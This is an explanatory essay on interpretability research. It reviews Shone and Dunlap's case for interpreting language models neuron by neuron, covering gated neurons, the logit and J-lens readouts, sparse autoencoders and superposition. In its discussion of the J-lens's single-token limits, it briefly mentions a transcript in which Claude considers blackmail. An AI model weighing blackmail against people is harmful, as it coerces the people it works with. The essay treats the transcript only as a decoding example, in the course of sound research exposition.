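# Shone and Dunlap's replies to three objections against interpreting language models neuron by neuron

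## What a neuron is and why researchers stopped relying on it

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) defends the single neuron as a unit for explaining language models. Most researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain in human terms what a neural network computes, had given up on that unit. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap wrote the research post in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog published it on 23 November 2026. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of a model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

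### From text to logits

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short string, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Shone and Dunlap take their opening example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the Llama 3 vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and a token covers 3.94 characters of English text on average. At each position in a text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

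Between the text and the logits, the model works on vectors. It starts by looking up a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. That vector passes through 32 layers, and every layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a result and adds it on, so that after layer i the vector is

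r(i) = r(i−1) + attention(i) + MLP(i).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get the logits. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can isolate the term that any one component added. That term is only the component's direct contribution, because later layers take the stream as input and their outputs depend on what earlier layers added.

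The neurons are in the MLP. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each MLP expands the 4,096 numbers of the stream into 14,336 hidden values and then compresses them back to 4,096. Each hidden unit is a neuron, and the value it computes for a given token is its activation. The model's 32 layers contain 458,752 neurons, whose weights account for about 5.6 billion of its parameters.

Neurons, the hidden units of an MLP, are a natural first place to look for meaning because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Rotating them before that step would change the result. The residual stream is different. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate its axes, adjust every matrix connected to it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before, so there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. In *Language Model Circuits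 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the neuron axes as a privileged basis, one where the architecture encourages concepts to line up with single units. The architecture doesn't guarantee that they will, and the dispute over neurons is largely about how far training makes this happen.

### The gated neuron

In the original transformer design, a neuron measured how strongly the stream pointed in one direction and added a fixed vector in proportion to the result. If the result was negative, the neuron added nothing.

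Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried giving each neuron two inputs that multiply each other. These neurons need three sets of weights instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. After 524,288 training steps, the prediction error on unseen text (log-perplexity, where lower is better) was 1.677 for the old design and 1.636 for SwiGLU, the variant that Llama now uses. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Developers still adopted the design because it improved predictions, and its effect on efforts to interpret neurons was accidental. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

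A gated neuron consists of three fixed vectors, each as long as the residual stream. The gate vector g and the up vector u handle the input. The output vector w is the neuron's column in the down projection, the matrix that compresses the hidden values back to the width of the stream. Let x be the residual stream at the current token, after a normalisation step that rescales it. The neuron's activation is

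a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

and the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream. The dot products g·x and u·x are single numbers that measure how far x points along g and along u. SiLU, which some papers call Swish, is the function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). For large positive z it returns almost exactly z, and for large negative z almost exactly zero. In between it dips slightly below zero: *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) puts its lowest value at about −0.28, reached when z is about −1.28.

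Suppose the gate input g·x is 3. SiLU then gives about 2.86, and the gate is open. If the up value u·x is −2, the activation is 2.86 × (−2), or about −5.7, and the neuron adds −5.7w to the stream. If the gate input drops to −1 and the up value stays the same, SiLU gives about −0.27, the activation is about 0.54, and the neuron adds 0.54w. This contribution is roughly a tenth the size of the first and points in the opposite direction.

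| Gate input g·x | SiLU(g·x) | Up value u·x | Activation a | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7w |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7w |
| −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | −0.54w |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 | 0.54w |

SiLU never falls below −0.28, so a neuron with a negative gate input would need an up value with a magnitude above 20 to match the −5.7 in the example. Large contributions nearly always come from neurons with a positive gate input.

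After training, w is the same for every token, and only the number a varies with context. In a companion post from the same day, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap therefore interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. On this view, the model has hundreds of thousands of built-in steering vectors, each with its own rule for when and how strongly to apply it.

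### Why the sign matters

With the old kind of neuron, it was enough to look at w. A gated neuron can either add w to the stream or subtract it, and these have opposite effects on the logits. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, add that flipping the signs of both u and w doesn't change what the neuron does, since the two minus signs cancel. The sign of w is therefore arbitrary, and interpreting w requires knowing which sign the activation takes when the gate is open.

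Shone and Dunlap's opening example illustrates this point. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the Llama model adds the token "John" in two quite different prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the fourth Gospel's author. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. Someone who inspected w itself, or who collected only the texts with the highest positive activations, would be looking at the wrong sign. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

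A neuron in another model shows that weak activations can matter too. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of its two inputs, and demonstrates it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. The neuron's output vector, w, corresponds closely to the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens the gate is open and the up value is negative, so the neuron subtracts w, typically before an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both inputs are positive, the strongest activations follow no obvious pattern; the top two fall on "door" and on the end of "volcanoes". The pattern is clearer when both inputs are negative, on 17.34% of tokens. SiLU's small negative output is then multiplied by a negative up value, so the neuron adds a little of w. The largest of these activations fall where "again" is the right next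 word or a plausible one, for instance after "once". A list of the strongest positive activations would have missed this pattern, because cases with an open gate would have filled the list. Gerstner and Schütze chose the neuron to demonstrate their tool, so it doesn't show how common such cases are, but it is evidence against assuming that a neuron with a closed gate never has an effect.

### The three objections

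Neurons were the first units researchers used to interpret deep networks. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount how early work found neurons that matched recognisable concepts, and how later work found neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation became superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The Llama model has 112 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. Language models also proved hard to interpret in practice. Elhage and colleagues left the MLPs out of most of their 2021 analysis, partly because they "had much less success in understanding MLP layers so far".

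Shone and Dunlap summarize this history as three objections. The first is that a single neuron activates on many unrelated inputs, which, if decisive, would mean that individual neurons cannot be interpreted. The second is that the way a model represents a concept appears to change from layer to layer. If so, the layers do not share coordinates, and a neuron in layer 5 cannot be usefully compared with one in layer 25. The third is that some computations, such as recalling facts, seem to involve many neurons at once, which would make a fact hard to remove or edit.

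These claims are separate, and some are more serious than others. If neurons responded to unrelated inputs, researchers couldn't interpret even one of them. If the only problem were shifting coordinates or scattered facts, individual neurons could still be clear, but researchers would struggle to combine their interpretations or act on them.

### What the field used instead

Shone and Dunlap observe that few interpretability tools now work on neurons. Some others work on directions in the residual stream. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect a property, such as whether a text is harmful, from the model's internal vectors. Researchers use steering vectors to change the model's behaviour. Lenses translate an intermediate vector into vocabulary. A recent example is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace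 in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It shows the words that a vector would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Other tools are separate models that describe activations in ordinary language.

The most direct replacement for neurons has been the learned dictionary, and its best-known form is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It takes an internal vector x and computes a much longer list of feature activations,

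f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds an approximation of x by adding up one learned direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training rewards the SAE for a close reconstruction and also limits how many features may be active at once. If superposition is right and each token involves only a few of the network's many concepts, the features that come out of this should correspond to single concepts even where the neurons do not.

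A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Its features can therefore stand in for the MLP's computation and be traced from one layer to the next. Cross-layer transcoders also predict the contributions to all later MLPs. The dictionaries that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features each, more than eleven times the number of neurons in one MLP of the Llama model.

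All of this takes extra training. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, at a single layer of the 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma Scope's dictionary with about 16,000 features was trained on 4 billion tokens and the one with a million features on 16 billion. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a typical transcoder on one layer took about three hours to train on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. Training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 chip-hours, while the training runs and searches for good settings on one layer of that model took about 300. These are small amounts of computing for a large laboratory, though the models are small too.

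The more serious problems concern accuracy, and Arora and colleagues list several. A dictionary only approximates the model, and the part it fails to reconstruct is left as an error term that nobody can interpret but that the model may still depend on. One concept can also split into several narrower features, or one feature can absorb part of another. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may stay inactive on "short" because a feature for that word is already active. As a result, learned features can also be polysemantic, which is the problem they were meant to solve. And since a dictionary fits one state of one model, following a model through its training requires more dictionaries.

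In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata objects to studying a second model built to approximate the first. Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, also complain that one must transform the model "before normal science can begin". Both criticisms are weak if the neurons are unreadable, since an imperfect dictionary would then be better than none. The view that neurons are unreadable was still respectable in 2026, including at Anthropic. In August, three months before Shone and Dunlap's post, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, described the neuron basis as polysemantic and presented dictionary learning as a way to address this.

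## How to read a neuron from what it adds to the model

When researchers call a neuron polysemantic, they usually mean that unrelated texts activate it. They check this by running the model over a large corpus, collecting the passages that activate the neuron most, and looking for a theme. This tells them what makes the neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap look instead at what the neuron contributes when it fires, and all three of their replies depend on being able to determine that contribution.

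A neuron's gate and up vectors determine when it fires, and a separate output vector w determines what it adds. Nothing in training requires all the inputs that need the same contribution to look alike. One neuron can fire on all of them, as the neuron that adds "John" does in its two prompts, and its top passages will then seem unrelated. Conversely, a neuron whose top passages share an obvious theme may add something with no clear connection to that theme.

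An advantage of reading w is that the result doesn't depend on which corpus the researcher searched, because w is fixed. But w is a list of numbers, which a person can't understand until a tool translates them.

### The logit lens and the J-lens

Tools of this kind are called lenses. mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into output a person can more or less interpret, usually a distribution over tokens. The simplest is the logit lens, which multiplies any earlier vector by the unembedding matrix U, as if it were the final vector.

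That is nearly right for a neuron in the last layer, but for a neuron in layer 5 of a 32-layer model, it leaves out the indirect effects of w through the later layers. Those layers may amplify w, cancel it, or add something in a quite different direction in response.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates the combined effect. Write r(ℓ, t) for the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t, and r(L, t′) for the final stream at the same position or a later one. If a researcher adds a small vector d to the first, the second changes by approximately

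[∂r(L, t′) / ∂r(ℓ, t)] d.

The expression in brackets is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final stream per unit of change in coordinate j at layer ℓ. In the Llama model, the matrix is 4,096 by 4,096. The formula includes later positions because attention can carry the effect of d to them.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes two things: the model's general tendency to turn d into certain words, and whatever the model happens to be doing with d in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the first, so they averaged over starting positions, later positions and a thousand sequences of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

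J(ℓ) = average of ∂r(L, t′) / ∂r(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying by the unembedding then gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores(d) = U J(ℓ) d.

The full readout also includes the model's final normalisation and a softmax. Each row of U J(ℓ) is one token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ. A token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with d. Setting J(ℓ) to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, turns the J-lens into the logit lens.

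A toy model with a two-dimensional stream and invented numbers shows how the two can differ. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "rain", (0, 1) for "music", (−1, 0) for "desert" and (0, −1) for "silence", and a neuron's output vector is w = (3, 1). The logit lens gives "rain" a score of 3 and "music" a score of 1, which suggests that this is a rain neuron.

Suppose researchers measure the Jacobian in two contexts. In the first, its rows are (0.2, 0) and (1, 1), which turn w into (0.6, 4) at the final layer. In the second, its rows are (0, 0.2) and (0.6, 1), which turn w into (0.2, 2.8). The averaged matrix has rows (0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 1), which turn w into (0.4, 3.4). The later layers nearly erase the first coordinate and add most of its value to the second, so the J-lens reads the neuron as a music neuron.

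| Word | Logit lens, w | J-lens, w | Logit lens, −w | J-lens, −w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 3 | 0.4 | −3 | −0.4 |
| music | 1 | 3.4 | −1 | −3.4 |
| desert | −3 | −0.4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| silence | −1 | −3.4 | 1 | 3.4 |

The last two columns are for a neuron that subtracts its vector. Both lenses are linear before normalisation, so negating the vector flips the sign of every score and reverses the order of the list. The John neuron adds −w, so one reads it from the bottom of the list for w.

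The two ends of the list happen to have opposite meanings here, but they need not. A neuron that promotes "John" when its activation has one sign will suppress "John" when it has the other, and suppressing a name isn't the same as promoting an opposite idea. The far end of the list may contain only word fragments.

### Does the J-lens find anything real?

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens mainly on whole activation vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote prompts where the model has to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. One question of this type, from Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page, is how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer "eight", the model presumably needs the concept "spider".

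Across six sets of such prompts, the J-lens ranked the hidden concept higher than the logit lens did. The margin was small on multi-step questions and large on four of the other sets. On one question whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" only in the upper layers, and returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below about 58% of the model's depth.

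A direction can be a good readout of a concept without the model using it, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened. Removing the J-lens direction for the hidden concept disturbed the model's output on multi-step questions about twice as much as removing the logit-lens direction. They also swapped one concept for another along their J-lens vectors to see whether the answer changed to match. It did in 42 of 48 cases for facts about countries, but in none of 48 for relations between numbers. In the number cases, the matching answer often appeared when they doubled the strength of the swap. Numbers therefore have named J-lens vectors, but these seem to capture too little of what the model calculates with.

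Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, ran the lens backwards on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to build steering vectors from a few words naming a behaviour, then added them to the stream. This worked well for simple behaviours such as answering in capital letters, but the vectors were brittle for complex behaviours that a few words couldn't capture. Shone and Dunlap treat a neuron's output vector as a steering vector that the model already contains, so these results bear on their method too. The words in a readout can correspond to real effects on behaviour in a small open model, but the correspondence is weaker when the behaviour is hard to describe in a few words.

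*J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports contrary evidence from two sizes of a much older model. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where it won the remaining layer by a single rank (220 against 221). Using more data and making several other changes to the set-up did not reverse this result.

How much the GPT-2 result counts against the J-lens depends on what the lens is used for. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. They regarded that as a point in its favour, because the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best exposed the steps leading to it. They also said they didn't know whether small models have the structure that the J-lens picks up. The GPT-2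 result is still a good reason not to assume that a more elaborate lens is better on every model. The logit lens takes little compute and can serve as a check on any neuron in the later layers, where the two lenses should roughly agree.

Results on newer open models are more encouraging. In *J-space, open models*, Elie fitted J-lens vectors for 4,096 common tokens and compared their geometry from layer to layer. In Qwen3-1.7B the layers fell into an early block, a long middle block and a short late one, much as in Claude. Elie is not a specialist and let an AI agent run the experiments almost autonomously, so I would not rely on any single number from them, but one finding helps in reading a word list. In the middle layers the 4,096 vectors spread over only about 200 to 600 effective directions, because the vectors for related words point in similar directions. A readout will therefore tend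 to show a group of related words and can't be expected to separate those with close meanings.

### A ranked list always has a top

Any vector, even a random one, produces a ranking. If a random vector's scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 128,000 would be more than four standard deviations above the average by chance. So the first word on a neuron's list is weak evidence by itself.

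Two things make a readout more convincing. The first few entries should belong together, and their scores should stand well clear of the rest. Gurnee and colleagues measured the latter with excess kurtosis,

κ = average of (s − μ)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3,

where s runs over the scores of all tokens, μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. A bell curve has a κ of zero, and a few extreme scores push it up quickly. They applied it to the features of a sparse autoencoder. One feature, active on phrases about numerical constraints, had a κ of 20.9, and its top words were forms of "limit" in several languages. A feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation had a κ of 0.5 and top words that had nothing to do with page numbers.

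Raising to the fourth power removes the sign, so w and −w have the same κ. This limits the measure's use for neurons, because a high value means that something stands out at one end of the list, or at both, but doesn't establish whether the neuron ever pushes in that direction with its gate open.

Normalisation can also mislead, because the readout rescales the vector before scoring it. An output vector that has almost no effect on later layers can get as confident-looking a list as one that they amplify. The raw scores preserve this difference. *An exploration of the J-lens* describes a related way to recover it, by splitting each Jacobian into perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they move the logits. A neuron that writes mostly along the weak directions has little average effect on the output, whatever words come first in its list.

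### How much of a vector the words cover

A few J-lens vectors usually account for what can be put into words at a given moment. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be built by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. The limit is essential because there are more tokens than dimensions, so with unlimited terms one could build practically any vector. A vector's J-space component is the nearest point in that set, and the remainder is the vector minus that component.

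The component is small, accounting for less than 10% of the variance of Claude's activations at every layer. The researchers also made vectors for specific concepts by averaging the model's activations when someone asks about them. A median of only 6 to 7% of the variance of these vectors lay in the J-space.

That small part was nevertheless especially important to what the model could report. The researchers asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped in another item before it answered. The new item entered the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials when they swapped along the J-space part of the concept vectors, and on 5% when they swapped along the remainder. The experiment shows that the two parts have different effects, and that a vector can represent a meaningful word even when most of its length lies outside the J-space. It does not show that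 6% of a vector normally outweighs the other 94%, because the researchers had rescaled both parts to the same size.

Gurnee and colleagues' measurements are less encouraging for neurons. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplified neurons' output vectors about as much as random ones. The researchers also looked for each neuron's closest match in a pool that was half J-lens vectors and half weight vectors from neurons in neighbouring layers. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60 to 65% in the middle layers, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

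So the typical neuron in Claude is not simply a word vector, but Shone and Dunlap's approach requires only that the readable part of w reflect what the neuron contributes. The medians don't show how many neurons have a meaningful readable part, and they come from neurons in Claude, whereas the John neuron is in Llama.

### Where the lens goes wrong

Averaging is the J-lens's main strength and also an obvious source of error. In the toy model, suppose later layers turned w into (0, 3) in half of all contexts and (0, −3) in the other half. The neuron would strongly promote "music" or "silence" every time it fired, but the averaged Jacobian would give it a score of zero for both. The readout can also mislead in less extreme cases, because the average covers ordinary text while the neuron fires only in the contexts its gate selects. If later layers transform w differently in those contexts than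 they do on average, the readout describes an effect that the neuron seldom has.

Elie adds that the measured Jacobian depends on the text used for averaging. Gurnee and colleagues found their main results robust to such choices, and restricting the text or dropping some positions brought no meaningful improvement. The J-lens beat the other lenses with as few as ten prompts. These results suggest that the typical readout is stable, but they provide little evidence about a neuron that hardly ever fires in the sample, such as one that fires on one kind of computer code.

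The average also combines an immediate effect with later ones. In the six open models that Elie measured, a nudge's effect on the next token was at most a quarter of its effect on the current output, and only 3 to 6% in the deepest layers. If a neuron prepares something for several tokens ahead, its effect on the current token could make that hard to spot.

Another limit is that every J-lens vector belongs to a single token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens has no vector of its own. On a transcript in which Claude considers blackmail, the lens could show the idea only as the fragment "black". It could show "photosynthesis" only as "phot". A neuron that adds either concept would appear to add only the fragment, so a reader could mistake blackmail for the colour black.

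Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using it, averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, and derived a direction for each word from the averages. This lens did decode "blackmail" and "photosynthesis". But it needs a few hundred runs of the model per word, and in early layers it sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate step. Its output is also still a list of words, which doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other.

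The largest gap is in the early layers. J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of Claude's layers. If the same proportion held for the 32-layer Llama model, the problem would affect around 150,000 neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues could not settle whether the lens fails in early layers or whether those layers contain little that a word could name. In one experiment that did not use the lens, they fed Claude blends of two country names in varying proportions and followed the resulting activation through the layers. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, which is also where readable J-lens content begins, it was close to the activation for one country or the other. So something in the model itself changes at that depth, and some early neurons may not correspond to any word.

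Yet better lenses do recover more. The R-lens, whose developers aimed it at early layers, changes how one computes the Jacobian. It replaces ordinary gradients in the backward pass with layerwise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing credit for an output among the inputs of each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built this into what they call the J++ lens. They had noticed that some positions in a text contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt an average that weights every position equally. Their method sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines them:

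J++(ℓ) = c₁J₁ + c₂J₂ + … + cₙJₙ.

The learned weights c in practice mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. A filter then removes words that recur without good reason. In their evaluations, the J++ lens revealed the hidden steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they ask readers to treat this result like a preliminary finding at a lab meeting.

The J++ lens is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens for reading a neuron's output vector w. For the same reason, it still reads w the same way in every context. It also keeps the J-lens's single-token vocabulary. One attraction of neurons is that they need no extra training, but the J++ lens needs a little to learn its weights.

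### Neurons with no clear readout

Vectors that no lens can read still affect what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for past tense and removed the part of the probe that overlapped with the J-space. A past-tense sentence still moved the probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. The model used the tense correctly when it continued such sentences. In another of their experiments, which Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, an intervention on the J-space representation of Spanish led Claude to answer "Victor Hugo" to a question about a passage, but Claude still continued the same passage in good Spanish. Removing the J-space barely affected performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

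Outside Anthropic, Pranav Viswanath split concept vectors in Llama-70B into their J-space part and the remainder, and injected each into the model. When asked, the model denied that anyone had injected the remainder. Viswanath then decoded the remainder with a natural-language autoencoder, a trained network that describes activations in sentences, and found that it still had causal effects.

A neuron whose readout makes no sense could therefore be doing several different things. It might handle grammar or track a position in a list. It might add a concept with a long name, or have strong effects that cancel in the average. It might also be what critics of the neuron basis expect, a mixture of unrelated concepts in which no word stands out. The J-lens gives much the same unhelpful list of words in each case.

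Output vectors with no readable theme limit what one can conclude from a count. If someone reads a thousand output vectors and finds two unrelated themes in ten of them, the result means something different if the other 990 each show a single theme than if 600 of them show none. Leaving out the unreadable vectors would make neurons look more monosemantic than the evidence warrants, and counting them all as polysemantic would be just as arbitrary.

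Shone and Dunlap also switch neurons off and move their outputs to other layers, which gives them evidence that doesn't come from a word list. Switching a neuron off measures its effect in a particular context, with all the later layers responding as they normally do. This can show that an unreadable neuron affects, say, where a comma goes, or that a readable neuron has no effect where its word list suggests it should. It isn't enough to show what an unreadable neuron represents, and for many of these neurons the passages that activate them may still be the best clue.

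## The first objection, that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs

Spelled out, the first objection is an argument in four steps:

1. Many neurons fire on unrelated inputs.
2. They do so because the network stores more concepts than it has neurons.
3. A single neuron therefore has no meaning of its own.
4. So researchers have to learn another unit, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

The objection's opening claim, that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, is its only observation. This behavior is called polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, criticizes many researchers and grantmakers for treating the two as the same thing. The difference matters because the case for large learned dictionaries depends mostly on superposition. If neurons mix concepts for some other reason, a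 simpler remedy might work.

### The evidence from 2020 to 2023

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that it responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* also lists cat legs. As far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared nothing that explained the response.

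*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes two similar results from language models. In 2020 Geva and others found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. In 2023 Gurnee and others studied several Pythia models with sparse probes, which are classifiers that must detect a concept from only a few neurons. They found many polysemantic neurons, but a small group of these could often identify a concept cleanly, even where no single neuron isolated it.

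The largest count came from OpenAI, also in 2023, where Bills, Cammarata and others gave GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and had it write a short explanation. A model then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on new text. For 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%), the explanation captured more than half of the variance in activations. Cammarata describes this as the project's most generous measure.

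A low score may mean that the neuron is incoherent, but it may also mean that GPT-4 explained a coherent neuron badly, or that the neuron has two clear functions, which one short description will capture poorly. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) sorted each neuron's activations into groups by meaning and revised the explanations against the neuron's real activations. These explanations predicted activations significantly better than single-pass ones, and the procedure found meanings that simpler methods had missed. Better tools therefore partly confirm that neurons are polysemantic, but they also make such neurons easier to describe.

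In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared neurons directly with learned features. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One neuron in this model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

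Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated neurons and features blind. Earlier ratings had relied on the inputs with the strongest activations, where a neuron can appear to have one meaning even though weaker activations reveal several. The researchers therefore divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features on a scale up to 14, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12.

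Another of their tests looked at outputs, the part of a neuron that Shone and Dunlap interpret. Anthropic's Claude received an explanation of a unit, written from the texts that activated it, and judged whether the unit promoted a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The result for neurons is poor, but the test measures how well a neuron's inputs predict its outputs, so a neuron with messy inputs would score badly even if its output were perfectly clear.

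In the same model, a search through neurons can easily miss a concept. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one learned feature was active. Only one neuron had any Arabic in its 20 strongest examples, and it appeared in just one of them. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

Whether that last neuron is polysemantic depends partly on what counts as a single concept, and "not English" is a reasonable one. Tigges and colleagues make the same point about neurons in general, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. It is also unclear how well the ratings apply to a modern model. The small transformer had 512 neurons for everything in its training text, compared with 458,752 in the Llama model, but Bricken and colleagues expected a model that small to represent fewer concepts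 as well.

Shone and Dunlap cite another problem, from a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and others, which is that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. For example, someone who searched a collection of scientific papers might call the neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean a citation neuron, while someone who searched web server logs might call it a neuron for HTTP requests, and neither would have any reason to doubt the label.

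### Three concepts in two neurons

Superposition would explain all of this. A layer with two neurons can give each of two concepts its own neuron. To store a third, it can arrange three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first number in each pair is the first neuron's activation when the concept is present, and the second number is the second neuron's. If the three concepts are present with strengths a, b and c, the two activations are

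n₁ = a − 0.5b − 0.5c

n₂ = 0.87b − 0.87c.

The first neuron responds to all three concepts. A raises its activation, while B and C lower it. An activation of −0.5 could mean B or C, and only the second neuron's activation distinguishes them.

To recover a concept, a later part of the network takes the dot product of (n₁, n₂) with that concept's direction. If only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero. The recovery is then exact. It stops being exact when concepts occur together:

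| Concepts present | n₁ | n₂ | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two concepts together read at half strength, and all three together cancel out.

How much of a problem superposition causes depends on how often concepts appear on the same token. If three concepts each appear independently on 1% of tokens, two or more coincide on about 1% of the tokens that contain any of them. If each appears on half of all tokens, that share rises to 57%. Superposition therefore works well for rare concepts and badly for common ones.

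*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. One of its small networks had to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network kept only two concepts when they were present most of the time, but stored all five when they were rare enough, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. A ReLU then filtered out much of the interference.

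Larger networks have room for many more concepts. A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. The angle between two random directions in that space typically has a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 in the example, so any two concepts can interfere very little.

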